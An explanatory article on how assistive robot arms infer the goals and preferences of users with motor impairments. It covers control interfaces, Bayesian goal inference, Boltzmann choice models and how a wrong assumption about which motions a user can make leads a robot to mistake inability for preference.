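# Inferring What Users with Motor Impairments Want from Assistive Robots

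## What does an assistive robot have to infer, and from what signals?

An assistive robot arm is a motorised arm, usually fixed to a powered wheelchair, that a person with a severe motor impairment can use to drink, open doors or pick things up. A typical arm has six or seven degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement), but the person steering it can often produce only one or two signals at a time, through a joystick, a few switches around the head, or their breath. Software can help by working out what the person wants and assisting with it, but it has to do this from sparse and noisy signals.

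*Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall, 2024) describes a 40-year-old woman with a spinal cord injury at the neck who used her breath to control a seven-jointed robot arm. Her task was to move a cup from a shelf to a table. A soft puff moved the arm one way along a single axis, and a soft sip moved it back. A hard puff or hard sip switched to another axis. Without software assistance, she succeeded twice, in 119 and 167 seconds, and had to switch axes 34 times on the first run and 49 on the second. A 58-year-old man with a similar injury needed 135 and 126 switches, took between seven and nine minutes a run, and succeeded only once.

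### The people and their interfaces

Chung, Styler and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic Assistance in Action*, interviewed eleven people who own such arms and use them at home. Three had muscular dystrophy, two had spinal muscular atrophy and two had spinal cord injuries. The others had multiple sclerosis, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), cerebral palsy and arthrogryposis (joint stiffness present from birth). They averaged 14 out of 128 points on a questionnaire about arm and hand function.

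Their control interfaces (the devices that turn a physical action into a signal) varied less than their diagnoses. Eight drove their wheelchairs with an ordinary hand joystick. Of the rest, one used a foot joystick, one a chin joystick, and one a head array. None used sip-and-puff, the breath-operated interface from the cup trial. Chung and colleagues cite an older clinical survey that put its share among wheelchair users at 6 percent. Researchers study it anyway because it is among the hardest interfaces to use and often the only one open to people with severe impairments, as Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) point out in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*. In *Turning Assistive Machines into Assistive Robots*, Argall (2015) calls it a paradox that the people who could gain most from these machines tend to find them hardest to operate.

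A two-axis joystick measures how far the user pushes it forwards, backwards or sideways, and the arm can move faster the further the stick goes. Users can also operate a joystick with the chin, as ten people without impairments did to fetch objects in *Control of a Wheelchair-Mounted 6DOF Assistive Robot With Chin and Finger Joysticks* (Rulik, Sunny and colleagues, 2022).

A head array is a set of pads around the headrest. *Curating User-Defined Interface Maps For Robot Teleoperation* (Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a head array on which the user taps a pad at the back, left or right, or presses a switch with the chin. Each of the four inputs is either on or off, so a firm tap and a light one produce the same signal.

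Sip-and-puff hardware measures breath pressure continuously, but clinical set-ups usually divide the range into four commands: soft sip, hard sip, soft puff and hard puff. Another scheme scrolls through the available movements on a screen. The user puffs when the right one lights up, then sips or puffs to move back and forth. *Intuitive sequence matching algorithm applied to a sip-and-puff control interface* (2020) describes this second scheme as the more common one commercially.

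### Control modes and what they cost

None of these interfaces can control all of the arm's movements at once, so designers divide the movements into control modes that the user switches between. The table shows an example from *Interface-Aware Trajectory Reconstruction of Limited Demonstrations for Robot Learning* (Barsoum, Nejati Javaremi and colleagues, 2026). Here x and y are the two horizontal directions and z is the vertical.

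| Mode | Two-axis joystick | Sip-and-puff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move along x and y | Move along x |
| 2 | Move along z, rotate about z | Move along y |
| 3 | Rotate about x and y | Move along z |
| 4 | Open or close the gripper | Rotate about x |
| 5 | – | Rotate about y |
| 6 | – | Rotate about z |
| 7 | – | Open or close the gripper |

In a simple reach, a user starts in mode 1 and moves the gripper to a cup that is farther away, higher and off to one side. The gripper must also turn about the vertical axis before it closes. With a joystick, the user controls both horizontal directions in mode 1, switches once for height and rotation, then switches twice more to pass mode 3 and reach the gripper mode, for a total of three switches. With sip-and-puff, the same reach needs modes 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, and stepping from mode 1 to mode 7 takes six switches.

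Now suppose the user reaches the gripper mode and notices that the hand is a centimetre too far to the left. If the modes run in a circle and the user can step through them in either direction with a hard sip or puff, the correction takes two switches out and two back, bringing the total to ten. A joystick user whose single mode button only steps forwards needs one press out and three back, bringing the total to seven. The owners that Chung and colleagues interviewed face the same imbalance between the two modes they use most. They need one press to go from horizontal movement to height and wrist rotation, but three to return.

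In *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), eleven people without disabilities used a three-axis joystick to make a seven-jointed arm move a banana, pour cereal and open a cabinet. With standard modes, they averaged 11.1 mode switches, 52.7 pauses and 111.9 seconds per task. With redesigned modes, in which the robot's hand travels in whatever direction it points, they averaged 7.4 switches, 31.2 pauses and 76.8 seconds. The redesign also changed how the arm moves within each mode, so the 35 seconds saved did not come only from less switching. The participants were young and had full use of their hands, so the figures are probably optimistic for the people these arms are meant for.

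For those people, the burden of switching can determine whether they use the arm at all. *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* (Kronhardt, Pascher and Gerken, 2023) cites interviews by Herlant and colleagues with three daily users of a JACO, a common wheelchair-mounted arm. The users said they had given up doing basic tasks such as eating with it because of the constant switching, and relied on caregivers instead. Herlant and colleagues also found that switching took up about 18 percent of task time.

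### Command, goal and manner

Suppose the woman reaching for the cup gives a hard puff. Software might try to recover several different facts about her from it.

Most immediately, the robot has to infer which command the user meant to give. Gopinath and colleagues distinguish the intended command, which the user was trying to signal, from the measured command, which the interface registered. For example, a user may intend a soft puff to raise the arm a little but blow too hard, causing the arm to change mode instead of moving.

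The user's goal, to get the cup rather than the bowl beside it, stays the same throughout the reach, even as she gives dozens of commands. In most work on assistive arms, "intent" means this goal.

She may also care how the arm does the task. Perhaps she wants it to keep the cup level, or to stay well away from her face even if that takes longer. A preference like this can hold across many reaches for different cups, so the software has more time to learn it, but a single command gives almost no evidence of it.

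Mistakes at the lower levels carry over to the higher ones. If the software treats the measured puff as the command the user intended, it records that she stopped approaching the cup and changed mode, which is weak evidence that she wanted something other than the cup.

### Noise, the body and the interface

Signals can be wrong for different reasons, which need different fixes. One reason is noise in a movement that the user can make and the interface can register. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues distinguish noise that arises in the person, for instance from a neuromuscular injury or mental overload, from noise that the interface adds. In their example, a joystick reads 80 degrees when the user intended 90. Gopinath and colleagues say sip-and-puff is especially prone to noise because the same breath both moves the robot arm and switches modes, breath is hard to regulate, users get tired,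 and saliva collects in the straw. Noise also affects users without motor impairments. Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues catalogued errors (activating the wrong channel, activating an extra one, failing to activate the right one) for a study in which none of the ten participants had a motor impairment.

Users may also be unable to make some movements. Argall lists limits on the bandwidth, duration and strength of the signals a person can produce. One user might be able to push a joystick forwards but lack the strength to pull it back. Another might be able to hold a head switch for only two seconds. Neither could produce the missing signal by trying again.

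Finally, some interfaces rule out certain movements, however skilled the user is. A sip-and-puff user cannot move the arm diagonally with the modes in the table, because each mode contains only one direction. Barsoum, Nejati Javaremi and colleagues give the example of a path that runs along y and then turns a corner to run along x. If the user had a joystick, the corner was probably deliberate, because they could have cut it. A sip-and-puff user could not, so the corner alone is not evidence that they wanted one, though they might have. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) describes the same problem for people who teach a robot by moving it with a joystick. The joystick may move the arm only in a flat plane, or only one mode at a time, even though the arm can move smoothly in three dimensions.

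Random noise tends to average out over many attempts, but a movement that the body or the interface rules out is missing from every one. More attempts therefore make the movement's absence look more like a settled habit.

### From a movement to what the user values

Shared autonomy is the control of one robot by a person and software together, with the software helping towards what it infers the person wants. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give a common formula for mixing the two:

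u_final = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_AI

Here u_human is the user's command, u_AI is the software's command, and α ranges from 0 (full user control) to 1 (full software control). If the user commands 10 centimetres per second forwards, the software commands 10 centimetres per second to the left, and α is 0.3, the arm moves forwards at 7 centimetres per second and left at 3. Many systems raise α as the software becomes more confident about the user's intent, so a wrong guess affects the arm's motion more when the software is confident in it. Users mostly want to hand over as little control as they can.

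To help a user do a task the way they want, software needs a representation of what they value. This is usually a reward function, which gives behaviour a numerical score. For someone who wants to keep coffee in the cup, carrying it level might score 2, carrying it tilted 1, and turning it over 0. Users don't write these scores down, so inverse reinforcement learning estimates them from behaviour, by finding a reward function that would make the observed behaviour a good choice.

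This requires an assumption about how people choose. The most common one is the Boltzmann model, in which people pick better options exponentially more often. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it as a general account of how robots can learn from people. For a robot motion ξ that the user produces as a demonstration, to show the robot what to do, it takes this form:

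P(ξ | r, C) = exp(β · r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β · r(ξ′)), where the sum runs over every ξ′ in C

The left side is the probability that a user with reward function r produces the motion ξ. C is the choice set, which contains all the motions this user could have produced with this interface. β sets how reliably the user picks the better option. Suppose the choice set holds only level carrying and tilted carrying, with the scores above. The user then carries the cup level 50 percent of the time at β = 0, 73 percent at β = 1, and more than 99 percent at β = 5.

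Inverse reinforcement learning uses Bayes' theorem to apply the formula in reverse, inferring the scores from the user's choices. Suppose the robot starts out giving equal probability to two hypotheses. In the first, the user wants the cup level, with the scores above. In the second, the user doesn't care, so both ways of carrying it score the same. With β = 1, the probability of level carrying is 73 percent under the first hypothesis and 50 percent under the second. One level carry therefore raises the robot's belief in the first hypothesis from 50 to 59 percent, and five in a row raise it to 87 percent.

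The Boltzmann model is convenient but fairly crude. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that this kind of noisy choice cannot account for all the ways people fall short of the best option. For example, the model predicts that users make a mistake less often the worse they consider it, but a user who controls a robot arm by breath is no less likely to puff too hard when the arm is next to their face.

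The choice set matters at least as much as β, and it is harder to get right. When the choice set contains level, tilted and overturned carrying, the model at β = 1 gives a 24 percent probability that the user who wants the coffee kept in the cup will carry it tilted. If level carrying is removed because this user cannot manage it with this interface, the probability rises to 73 percent, even though the user's wishes are the same. Jeon and colleagues warn that with demonstrations the robot is not given a list of the options, so it has to assume one and may assume wrongly. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives an everyday example in which a shopper buys the expensive peanuts only because she never noticed the cheap ones.

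*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) illustrates the problem for assistive arms with a coffee cup. A user steers the arm to carry the cup across a table, and the cup tilts on the way. The user may have meant to tilt it or may have been unable to keep it upright, and the recorded motion is the same in both cases. The robot therefore needs a way to avoid assuming that users do not want what they cannot do.

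## How does a robot infer a goal from joystick or sip-and-puff commands?

The Boltzmann model can score a whole motion, but to help during a reach, the robot has to guess the goal from the first few commands and revise the guess as more come in. Most systems do this with Bayes' theorem. The robot assigns a probability to each candidate goal and updates these probabilities, which engineers call its belief, after every command.

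### From commands to a belief

The robot's software usually uses a camera to find the objects within reach, and treats each object, or each way of grasping it, as a candidate goal. For each goal, the robot then calculates a cost-to-go, which is the time, distance or effort still needed to reach the goal from the arm's current position. The cost-to-go for a cup, for example, falls when a command moves the arm closer to it and rises when a command moves the arm away.

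Next the robot needs a likelihood, meaning the probability that a user who wanted a given goal would give a given command. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, use a maximum-entropy model. It assumes that people tend to choose cheaper motions, and otherwise assumes as little about them as possible:

P(u | x, g) = exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u))

Here x is the arm's position, u is the user's command and g is a goal. Q_g(x, u) is the cost of giving that command now and then continuing to the goal. V_g(x) is −log Σ exp(−Q_g(x, u′)), where the sum runs over every command u′ the model allows. It makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann model again, with costs in place of rewards, single commands in place of whole motions, and β set to 1.

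The robot then updates its belief using Bayes' theorem. It multiplies each goal's old probability by the likelihood of the latest command under that goal, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose cup A is straight ahead of the arm and cup B is to its right, and the user can signal either "forward" or "right". For each cup, the wrong command carries a penalty 1 unit higher than the correct one. If the total penalty for reaching cup A is 4 units after "forward" and 5 after "right", V is 3.69. A user who wants cup A then signals "forward" with probability exp(3.69 − 4), or 73 percent, and "right" with probability 27 percent. These probabilities swap for a user who wants cup B. They depend only on the 1-unit difference between the commands, not on the totals.

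| Commands so far | Cup A | Cup B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Forward | 73% | 27% |
| Forward, forward | 88% | 12% |
| Forward, forward, forward | 95% | 5% |
| Forward, forward, forward, right | 88% | 12% |

Each "forward" multiplies the odds on cup A by about 2.7, and each "right" divides them by the same amount. In general, the factor is exp(β × cost difference). At β = 3, a single "forward" would raise the probability of cup A to 95 percent, while at β = 0.3 it would take ten. So β controls how much a command counts as evidence, and a robot with β set too high will treat a slip of the hand as strong evidence of the user's goal.

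A real joystick gives a direction instead of a word, so many systems use a shortcut and measure how well the user's push lines up with the direction the robot itself would move towards each goal. They use the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. If the user pushes the stick 20 degrees to the right of cup A and 70 degrees away from cup B, the cosines are 0.94 and 0.34. Putting these into the same exponential with β = 1 gives cup A a probability of about 65 percent after that one push.

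With sip-and-puff, the robot first uses the current control mode to translate the breath into a movement. It then infers the goal by assuming the user intended that movement.

Javdani and colleagues infer the goal only from the user's commands, not from the path the arm has taken, because the robot also moves the arm. Suppose the robot assigns a 60 percent probability to cup A being the goal and nudges the arm towards it. A method that used the arm's path as evidence would then raise that probability, even though the user had done nothing. The robot would give more help towards A, which would raise the probability again.

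### Waiting for confidence, or helping with several goals at once

In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), the robot predicts the user's goal, then blends its own command for that goal with the user's command, using a weight α. Such methods are called predict-then-act. The robot's weight depends mainly on its confidence in the predicted goal, though the paper's user study suggested that it should also depend on who the user is and how much the robot can rely on them.

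One common measure of confidence is how close the robot's hand is to a goal, calculated as 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the nearest goal and D is a cut-off beyond which confidence is zero. With a cut-off of 20 centimetres, the robot's confidence is 75 percent at a distance of 5 centimetres, and it gives no help beyond 20. This caution is useful because help towards the wrong object is often worse than none. But it also means the robot gives no help during the long first part of the reach, when a sip-and-puff user has to give many of the commands.

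Javdani and colleagues noticed that a robot can often help before it knows the goal. If a cup stands ahead to the left and a bowl ahead to the right, moving forwards is useful either way. They treat the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing actions when something important is hidden, in this case the goal. Solving such a model exactly takes too much computation. Their approximation, hindsight optimization, scores each possible robot action as though the goal would become known immediately afterwards:

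Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) · Q_g(x, a, u)

Here b(g) is the probability of goal g, and Q_g is the cost of taking the robot action a now, while the user commands u, and then finishing g as well as possible. The sum runs over all the goals, and the robot looks for the action that makes it smallest. With some invented costs for the cup and the bowl:

| Robot's action | Cost if cup | Cost if bowl | Expected cost at 50% cup | Expected cost at 95% cup |
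|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8 | 11 | 9.5 | 8.15 |
| Forward | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Right | 11 | 8 | 9.5 | 10.85 |

The robot goes forward at even odds and turns left once the probability that the user wants the cup passes two thirds. A predict-then-act robot would do nothing at even odds.

Javdani and colleagues also penalize the robot in proportion to the squared difference between its action and the user's command, so that it doesn't simply take over. Because the approximation treats the goal as if it were about to become clear, the robot never moves just to find out what the user wants. They think this suits the setting, since users would probably find such moves annoying.

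Ten people with experience in robotics tried both approaches, using a pair of joysticks to steer the arm and grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. With hindsight optimization they finished significantly faster (p = 0.006) and gave significantly less input (p = 0.021). They noticed the gain in speed, but one complained of "feeling it has a mind of it's own". On a seven-point scale, participants rated their willingness to use hindsight optimization at 4.1, against 4.9 for blending. When asked to choose between the two on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), they averaged 2.9. Neither preference result was statistically significant, though with ten participants the study could easily have missed a real difference. The lean towards blending is still surprising, because earlier studies had found that people were happy to give up some control if it saved time.

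In a later feeding study by the same group, the predict-then-act method assisted only 31 percent of the time and took an average of 29.4 seconds to first reach its confidence threshold. Hindsight optimization has no such threshold, so it can assist from the start.

Earlier help is not always better. In recordings from the grasping study, some of the users who preferred hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the work and gave just enough input to steer it to the correct object. Those who preferred blending often opposed the robot's movements, which suggests that it was taking a route they would not have chosen. A robot with the correct goal can still be unpleasant to use if it pursues that goal in a way the user dislikes, and a belief over goals does not represent how the user wants the goal to be reached.

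### Fitting the model to the person

The two-cup example used β = 1 for every user. Someone with a tremor should probably have a lower value than someone without one. With a β set for each user, the robot could give less weight to each command from the person with the tremor.

In *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, Jain and Argall (2018) built a method with an adjustable β, which they call a rationality index. Their robot infers the goal from the hand's distance to each goal and from how well the user's command agrees with the command the robot would choose for that goal. It averages this evidence over two seconds to smooth out brief corrections.

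Their robot also allows for people changing their minds. Before taking in new evidence, it moves a little probability from each goal to the others:

b_t(g) ∝ P(θ_t | g) · Σ P(g | g′) · b_{t−1}(g′)

Here θ_t is the latest evidence, and P(g | g′) is the probability that a user who wanted g′ a moment ago now wants g. Jain and Argall set the chance that the goal changes at each step to 10 percent.

The allowance makes a large difference when the user does change goal. Suppose the user in the two-cup example gives ten "forward" commands and then decides on cup B. The robot needs two "right" commands before it considers cup B more likely, instead of the eleven it would need without the allowance. In ordinary cases, the allowance makes the robot somewhat less confident, so three "forward" commands bring cup A to 91 percent instead of 95.

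The robot decides how much to help based on the difference in probability between the user's two most likely goals. It gives no assistance when the difference is 30 percentage points or less. Its share of control, α, reaches a maximum of 0.7 when the difference exceeds 90 points, so the user always keeps at least 30 percent of the control.

However, the robot changes the distance to each goal when it assists, so if it uses that distance as evidence, part of the evidence for its guess comes from its own movement. Javdani and colleagues set out to avoid this feedback loop. The cap on assistance and the allowance for changed goals probably limit this problem, since a user can correct the robot's guess by pushing the other way.

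Jain (2019), in *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*, fitted β separately to each person. Each participant first steered the arm through a training task with known goals. An optimiser then searched for the value of β that gave the lowest log-loss, a penalty based on the probability the robot assigned to the true goal. The penalty is 0.05 if the robot gives the true goal a probability of 95 percent, but 3 if it gives it only 5 percent. Penalising confident mistakes this heavily is sensible here because the robot pushes harder when it is confident.

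Of the thirty participants, twenty-four had no motor impairment and six were potential users of such arms: four with spinal cord injuries, one with muscular dystrophy and one with cerebral palsy. Half of each group used a three-axis joystick and half used sip-and-puff. In three tasks they reached for objects on a table, and in the fourth they poured into bowls and placed things in a dish rack. They did everything first without assistance and then with it, and in some trials Jain asked them to switch goals partway.

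Predictions were significantly better (lower log-loss) with a participant's own β than with other participants' values (p < 0.001). The fitted values were higher for joystick users than for sip-and-puff users, so a joystick command was generally better evidence of the user's goal.

Jain compared the method with two older ones. The first considers only which goal is nearest at the moment, and it did worst almost everywhere. The second considers the whole path so far, much as Dragan and Srinivasa's predictor does. It did best when people kept to one goal, but it couldn't recover when they switched goals. When people switched, Jain and Argall's full method did best, and it also beat a version of itself that used distance but ignored the user's commands.

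The advantage was weakest with the three-axis joystick, where Jain expected inference to be easiest because a joystick can express much more than a sip-and-puff device. For the six people with impairments, inference was often harder with the joystick. Among those who used it and kept to one goal, adding their commands to the distance evidence brought no improvement. Jain suggests that weak or shaky hands made the joystick signals noisier, while the simpler interface left less room for error.

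That is plausible, but a different group of only three people with impairments used each interface, so the result may reflect who was in each group. The result also doesn't contradict the higher β for joystick users, since most of the participants had no impairment. Someone choosing an interface for a particular person should measure how well that person's signals predict their goals, rather than assume that more signals are better.

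The assistance worked with both interfaces. Participants with and without impairments finished faster and switched modes less often with help than when they steered alone (p < 0.001). Those with impairments rated the usefulness of the full method's help 6.9 out of 7 with the joystick and 6.6 with sip-and-puff.

Inferring a goal from a robot arm's movement is hard for people too. In another part of the work, twelve people watched the arm replay 30 reaches that an expert had steered, and tried to name each target while the arm was moving. They were right more often than wrong, but they often said they weren't sure. A robot that never reports uncertainty is therefore probably more confident than the movement justifies.

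### What the user is assumed to be like

All these methods begin with a list of goals, and Bayes' theorem can only divide probability among the goals on the list. If the user wants to slide the cup aside to reach a napkin, and the list contains only "grasp cup A" and "grasp cup B", the robot will still favour one of the cups, in the worst case with high confidence.

Recent work tries to build the list of possible goals during the task. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a language model a description of the scene and of what the user has done so far, and ask it to propose goals such as opening the oven. The robot collects proposals until no more than 5 percent of them have come up only once, because few likely goals should then be missing. It then updates its belief as usual, with the cosine measure. If the user's commands point away from every proposed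 goal, the robot returns full control to the user.

Twelve people from a university campus tried this with a joystick. They succeeded about as often as with unassisted steering and took about as long, but spent less of that time steering, and eleven of them preferred it to the alternatives. Fu and colleagues gave the robot only 10 percent of the control, and only once a goal had passed 80 percent probability, so participants could easily override a wrong guess with the joystick. Overriding the same guess would take more effort for someone who has to change modes to do it.

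*Assistron* (2026) combines Bayesian inference with a pretrained model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. Its users gave spoken and joystick commands and had to be active for 56.5 percent of the task, about half as much as with a joystick alone. People who were slower with the plain joystick saved more time with the help (r = 0.762). Part of this correlation probably arises because a slow joystick run leaves more time to save, but the result is still encouraging for users who find steering hard. However, in *Towards Shared Control in Clutter*, Welser, Quere and colleagues (2026) call correct assistance in cluttered scenes with many possible tasks a key open challenge.

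The methods also assume that the user steers as though the robot weren't helping. Javdani and colleagues acknowledge this, but some of their own participants adapted to the robot by letting it do the work. When such a user gives no command, it may mean that the robot is doing fine, and a strong push to the left may be an attempt to cancel the robot's drift to the right. A robot that treats either as direct evidence about the goal can infer the wrong one.

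In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (2024), Aronson and Short tested how far this adaptation goes by using "assistance" that drove the arm away from the cup participants were trying to pick up. Participants could learn to correct for it and still reach the cup. In *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024), Aronson and Short therefore propose analysing the assistance as a dynamical system that the user has to operate, which avoids assuming how the user will behave.

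Users adapt to the robot without fully knowing what goal it has inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has correctly inferred that the user wants a tissue, but the user doesn't know this and can't tell whether to keep steering or let go. The paper proposes that the robot move in a way that makes its guess obvious. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), 25 people did two tasks with either visual feedback or speech and other sounds indicating the inferred goal, while the assistance stayed the same. The feedback helped them and the robot settle on a shared goal sooner. But it also gives users more reason to respond to the robot's guess, so their commands depend even more on what the robot is doing.

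The model can instead include how the user reacts to the robot. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), the robot estimates both the user's goal and how willing the user is to change it. If the user seems willing, the robot keeps steering toward the goal it rates best. Otherwise, it follows the user. This method doesn't assume that users are always right about their goals, but the robot can mistake giving in for agreement.

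Finally, the methods assume that the user could have given any command in the model. In the two-cup example, "forward" counts against cup B because a user who wanted cup B would probably have said "right". If this user cannot signal "right", that inference has no basis, but the robot still assigns cup A a probability of 95 percent. The cosine shortcut has the same problem, though it is harder to see, because it compares the user's command with the direction the robot would take, which may be a diagonal that no single sip or puff can produce. Lowering β makes the robot slower to reach its conclusion, but each "forward" still counts in favour of cup A.

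## When does a robot mistake inability for preference?

The mistake occurs in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which sums over the choice set. If the robot includes motions that the user cannot produce, it compares her with a more able person and attributes the difference between them to her preferences.

### Two cups and one command

Cup A is again straight ahead and cup B is to the right. This time the user wants cup B but cannot signal "right", perhaps because she lacks the strength to push the joystick sideways. She signals "forward" three times because it is the only command she can give.

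A robot that assumes she can also signal "right" becomes 95 percent sure that she wants cup A, just as it did with the able user. If the robot used her true choice set, the sum would contain only the term for "forward", so that command would have a probability of 1 whichever cup she wanted. The robot's belief would then stay at 50 percent however often she gave the command.

Many real cases lie in between. A sip-and-puff user may be able to move the arm right, but only after switching modes. The middle row of this table shows a case where switching adds 3 units to the cost of every "right".

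| What the robot assumes about "right" | Cup A after three "forward" commands |
|---|---|
| As easy to signal as "forward" | 95% |
| Costs the user 3 extra units | 58% |
| Impossible | 50% |

A user can usually also give no command, which makes "forward" slightly informative again. In the original example, "forward" carries a penalty of 4 units for a user who wants cup A and 5 for one who wants cup B. If doing nothing carries a penalty of 5.5 units for either user, three "forward" commands raise the robot's estimated probability that the user wants cup A to 69 percent, even when "right" is impossible.

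The wrong belief is also hard for this user to correct. Under a rule like Jain and Argall's, the robot takes 70 percent of the control once one goal leads by more than 90 percentage points. A fourth "forward" would put cup A 96 points ahead. An able user would respond by pushing right, but this user cannot give that command.

### The spilled coffee

In the two-cup example, the correct choice set only removes false evidence, but it can also reverse the robot's conclusion, as in Jonnavittula and Losey's coffee example. In that example, the user spills 75 percent of the coffee even when carrying the cup as carefully as they can. The robot considers two opposite reward functions, one for keeping the cup upright and one for spilling, and initially treats them as equally likely.

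To put numbers on this, let the score be minus the fraction spilled if the user wants the cup upright, and plus the fraction spilled if she wants to spill. Let β be 5, and let the robot's choice set contain five ways of carrying the cup. The Boltzmann model then gives these probabilities:

| Coffee spilled | If she wants the cup upright | If she wants to spill |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 20% | 2% |
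| 50% | 6% | 6% |
| 75% | 2% | 20% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 71% |

A 75 percent spill is about twelve times as likely from someone who wants to spill as from someone who wants the cup upright, so the robot's belief in "wants to spill" rises from 50 to 92 percent. Most of the error comes from the first row, which gives a level carry a 71 percent probability when the user wants the cup upright, even though this user cannot carry it level.

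A choice set limited to what she can do has two options, spilling 75 percent or spilling 100 percent. A user who wants the cup upright would choose the smaller spill 78 percent of the time, and one who wants to spill would choose it 22 percent of the time. With this choice set, the same demonstration raises the robot's belief that she wants the cup upright to 78 percent.

The error may get worse if the robot's choice set omits something the user can do. If the set includes carries that spill from 0 to 75 percent of the cup's contents but leaves out overturning the cup, her best effort becomes the worst carry in the set. The robot then assigns a 98 percent probability to her wanting to spill.

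Freedman and colleagues simulated both kinds of error in grid worlds where a robot had to learn how much a person minded crossing lava. They measured regret, the reward lost by learning from the wrong choice set. When the robot's set contained all the person's options plus a better one that the person lacked, the mean regret was 0.23. When the robot's set also omitted some of the person's options, the mean was 2.06 and the worst case 24.7. The median was zero in both conditions, so the errors often didn't affect the robot's performance, but they occasionally caused a large loss of reward.

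The two papers give opposite advice about whether a robot should risk overestimating or underestimating a user's abilities. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that if the user always picks her best option, a robot that overestimates her abilities can become certain of the wrong reward function, while one that underestimates them at worst learns nothing. They therefore prefer small choice sets. Freedman and colleagues suggest large ones, which are less likely to omit something the person can do. In their simulations, an oversized set did no harm on average when the person could produce the best option (mean regret −0.04). The regret of 0.23 came from cases where the best option was out of reach. Someone steering a seven-jointed arm by breath usually can't produce the best option, so the case for large sets looks weak for such users.

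### Why allowing for noise is not enough

A robot could treat the user's spills as noise and use a lower β. This table shows how the lower β changes the robot's belief after one demonstration with a 75 percent spill.

| β | "Wants to spill", if the robot assumes all five carries | "Wants it upright", if it assumes only the two she can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 56% |
| 5 | 92% | 78% |
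| 10 | 99% | 92% |

As with the cups, lowering β weakens the wrong conclusion but never reverses it. With all five carries in the set, the odds on "wants to spill" are exp(β/2), which is greater than 1 for every β above zero. Repeated demonstrations also offset a low β, because N identical demonstrations give odds of exp(Nβ/2). After five demonstrations at β = 1, the robot assigns a 92 percent probability to "wants to spill", the same as after one demonstration at β = 5.

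Estimating β from the user's behaviour doesn't help either. Suppose she spills exactly 75 percent ten times in a row, and the robot assumes she could have carried the cup in any of the five ways. If she wants the cup upright, the best-fitting value is β = 0, which means she chooses at random and each spill has a 20 percent chance. If she wants to spill, a β of about 2.3 gives a 75 percent spill a 26 percent chance. The ten demonstrations are therefore about 14 times as likely if she wants to spill as if she wants the cup upright. The robot can conclude that she doesn't care or that she wants to spill, but not that she is doing her best.

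*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* draws the same distinction. Its demonstrators are competent and choose well among the actions the joystick allows, unlike someone who makes random errors.

In simulations, robots can also mistake other human limits for preferences. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with systematic biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead. Assuming that these people merely made random errors harmed the robot's inferences far more than the biases themselves did. For example, someone with this bias might walk to a small reward because a larger one is too many steps away to figure in the plan. A robot that assumed random errors would infer that the person valued the two rewards almost equally.

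*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tested a more flexible version of the standard approach on a simulated driver with limited attention. The learning algorithm started with the driver's true reward function and could add further rewards and adjust the noise, the rate of random actions and the weight on future rewards, but it still could not capture how the driver behaved. Both studies concern mental limits in simulated people, but the mathematical problem is the same when the limit is physical.

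In the Boltzmann formula, β and the reward appear only as a product, so if the robot is free to infer any scores, a wrong β only stretches or shrinks them and the user's ranking of the options stays the same. A wrong assumption about what actions do, however, can change the ranking. A robot makes this error if it assumes that "right" would move the arm for a user who cannot signal "right". Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the Boltzmann model is robust to several kinds of error, but not to even a slight error about what actions do. In the worst case, the inferred reward function can be almost unrelated to the true one, even with unlimited data. The proof doesn't show how often the worst case occurs.

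### When an untaken option is evidence

Not choosing an option is evidence about preference only if the option was available. People learn this early. Pesowski, Denison and Friedman (2016), in *Young children infer preferences from a single action*, found that three- and four-year-olds infer a preference when someone takes the worse of two toys. From about age five, children also consider whether something physically prevented the person from taking the better one.

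However, they don't apply the principle reliably. In *How barriers become invisible* (Amemiya, Heyman and Walker, 2024), 133 children aged 5 to 12 heard about girls choosing toys at school. In one version, a small girl took a boat from a low shelf while a plane sat on a high one. The correct response was that her choice didn't show she liked the boat more, because she couldn't reach the plane. Children who heard about three girls in a row with the same problem became less likely to give this response. Those who had first heard about girls with both toys within reach were more sensitive to the barrier. Amemiya and colleagues suggest that people stop noticing constraints that stay the same. A permanent impairment and a fixed interface also stay the same, so designers of assistive robots may overlook them too, though a study of children and toys can't establish that.

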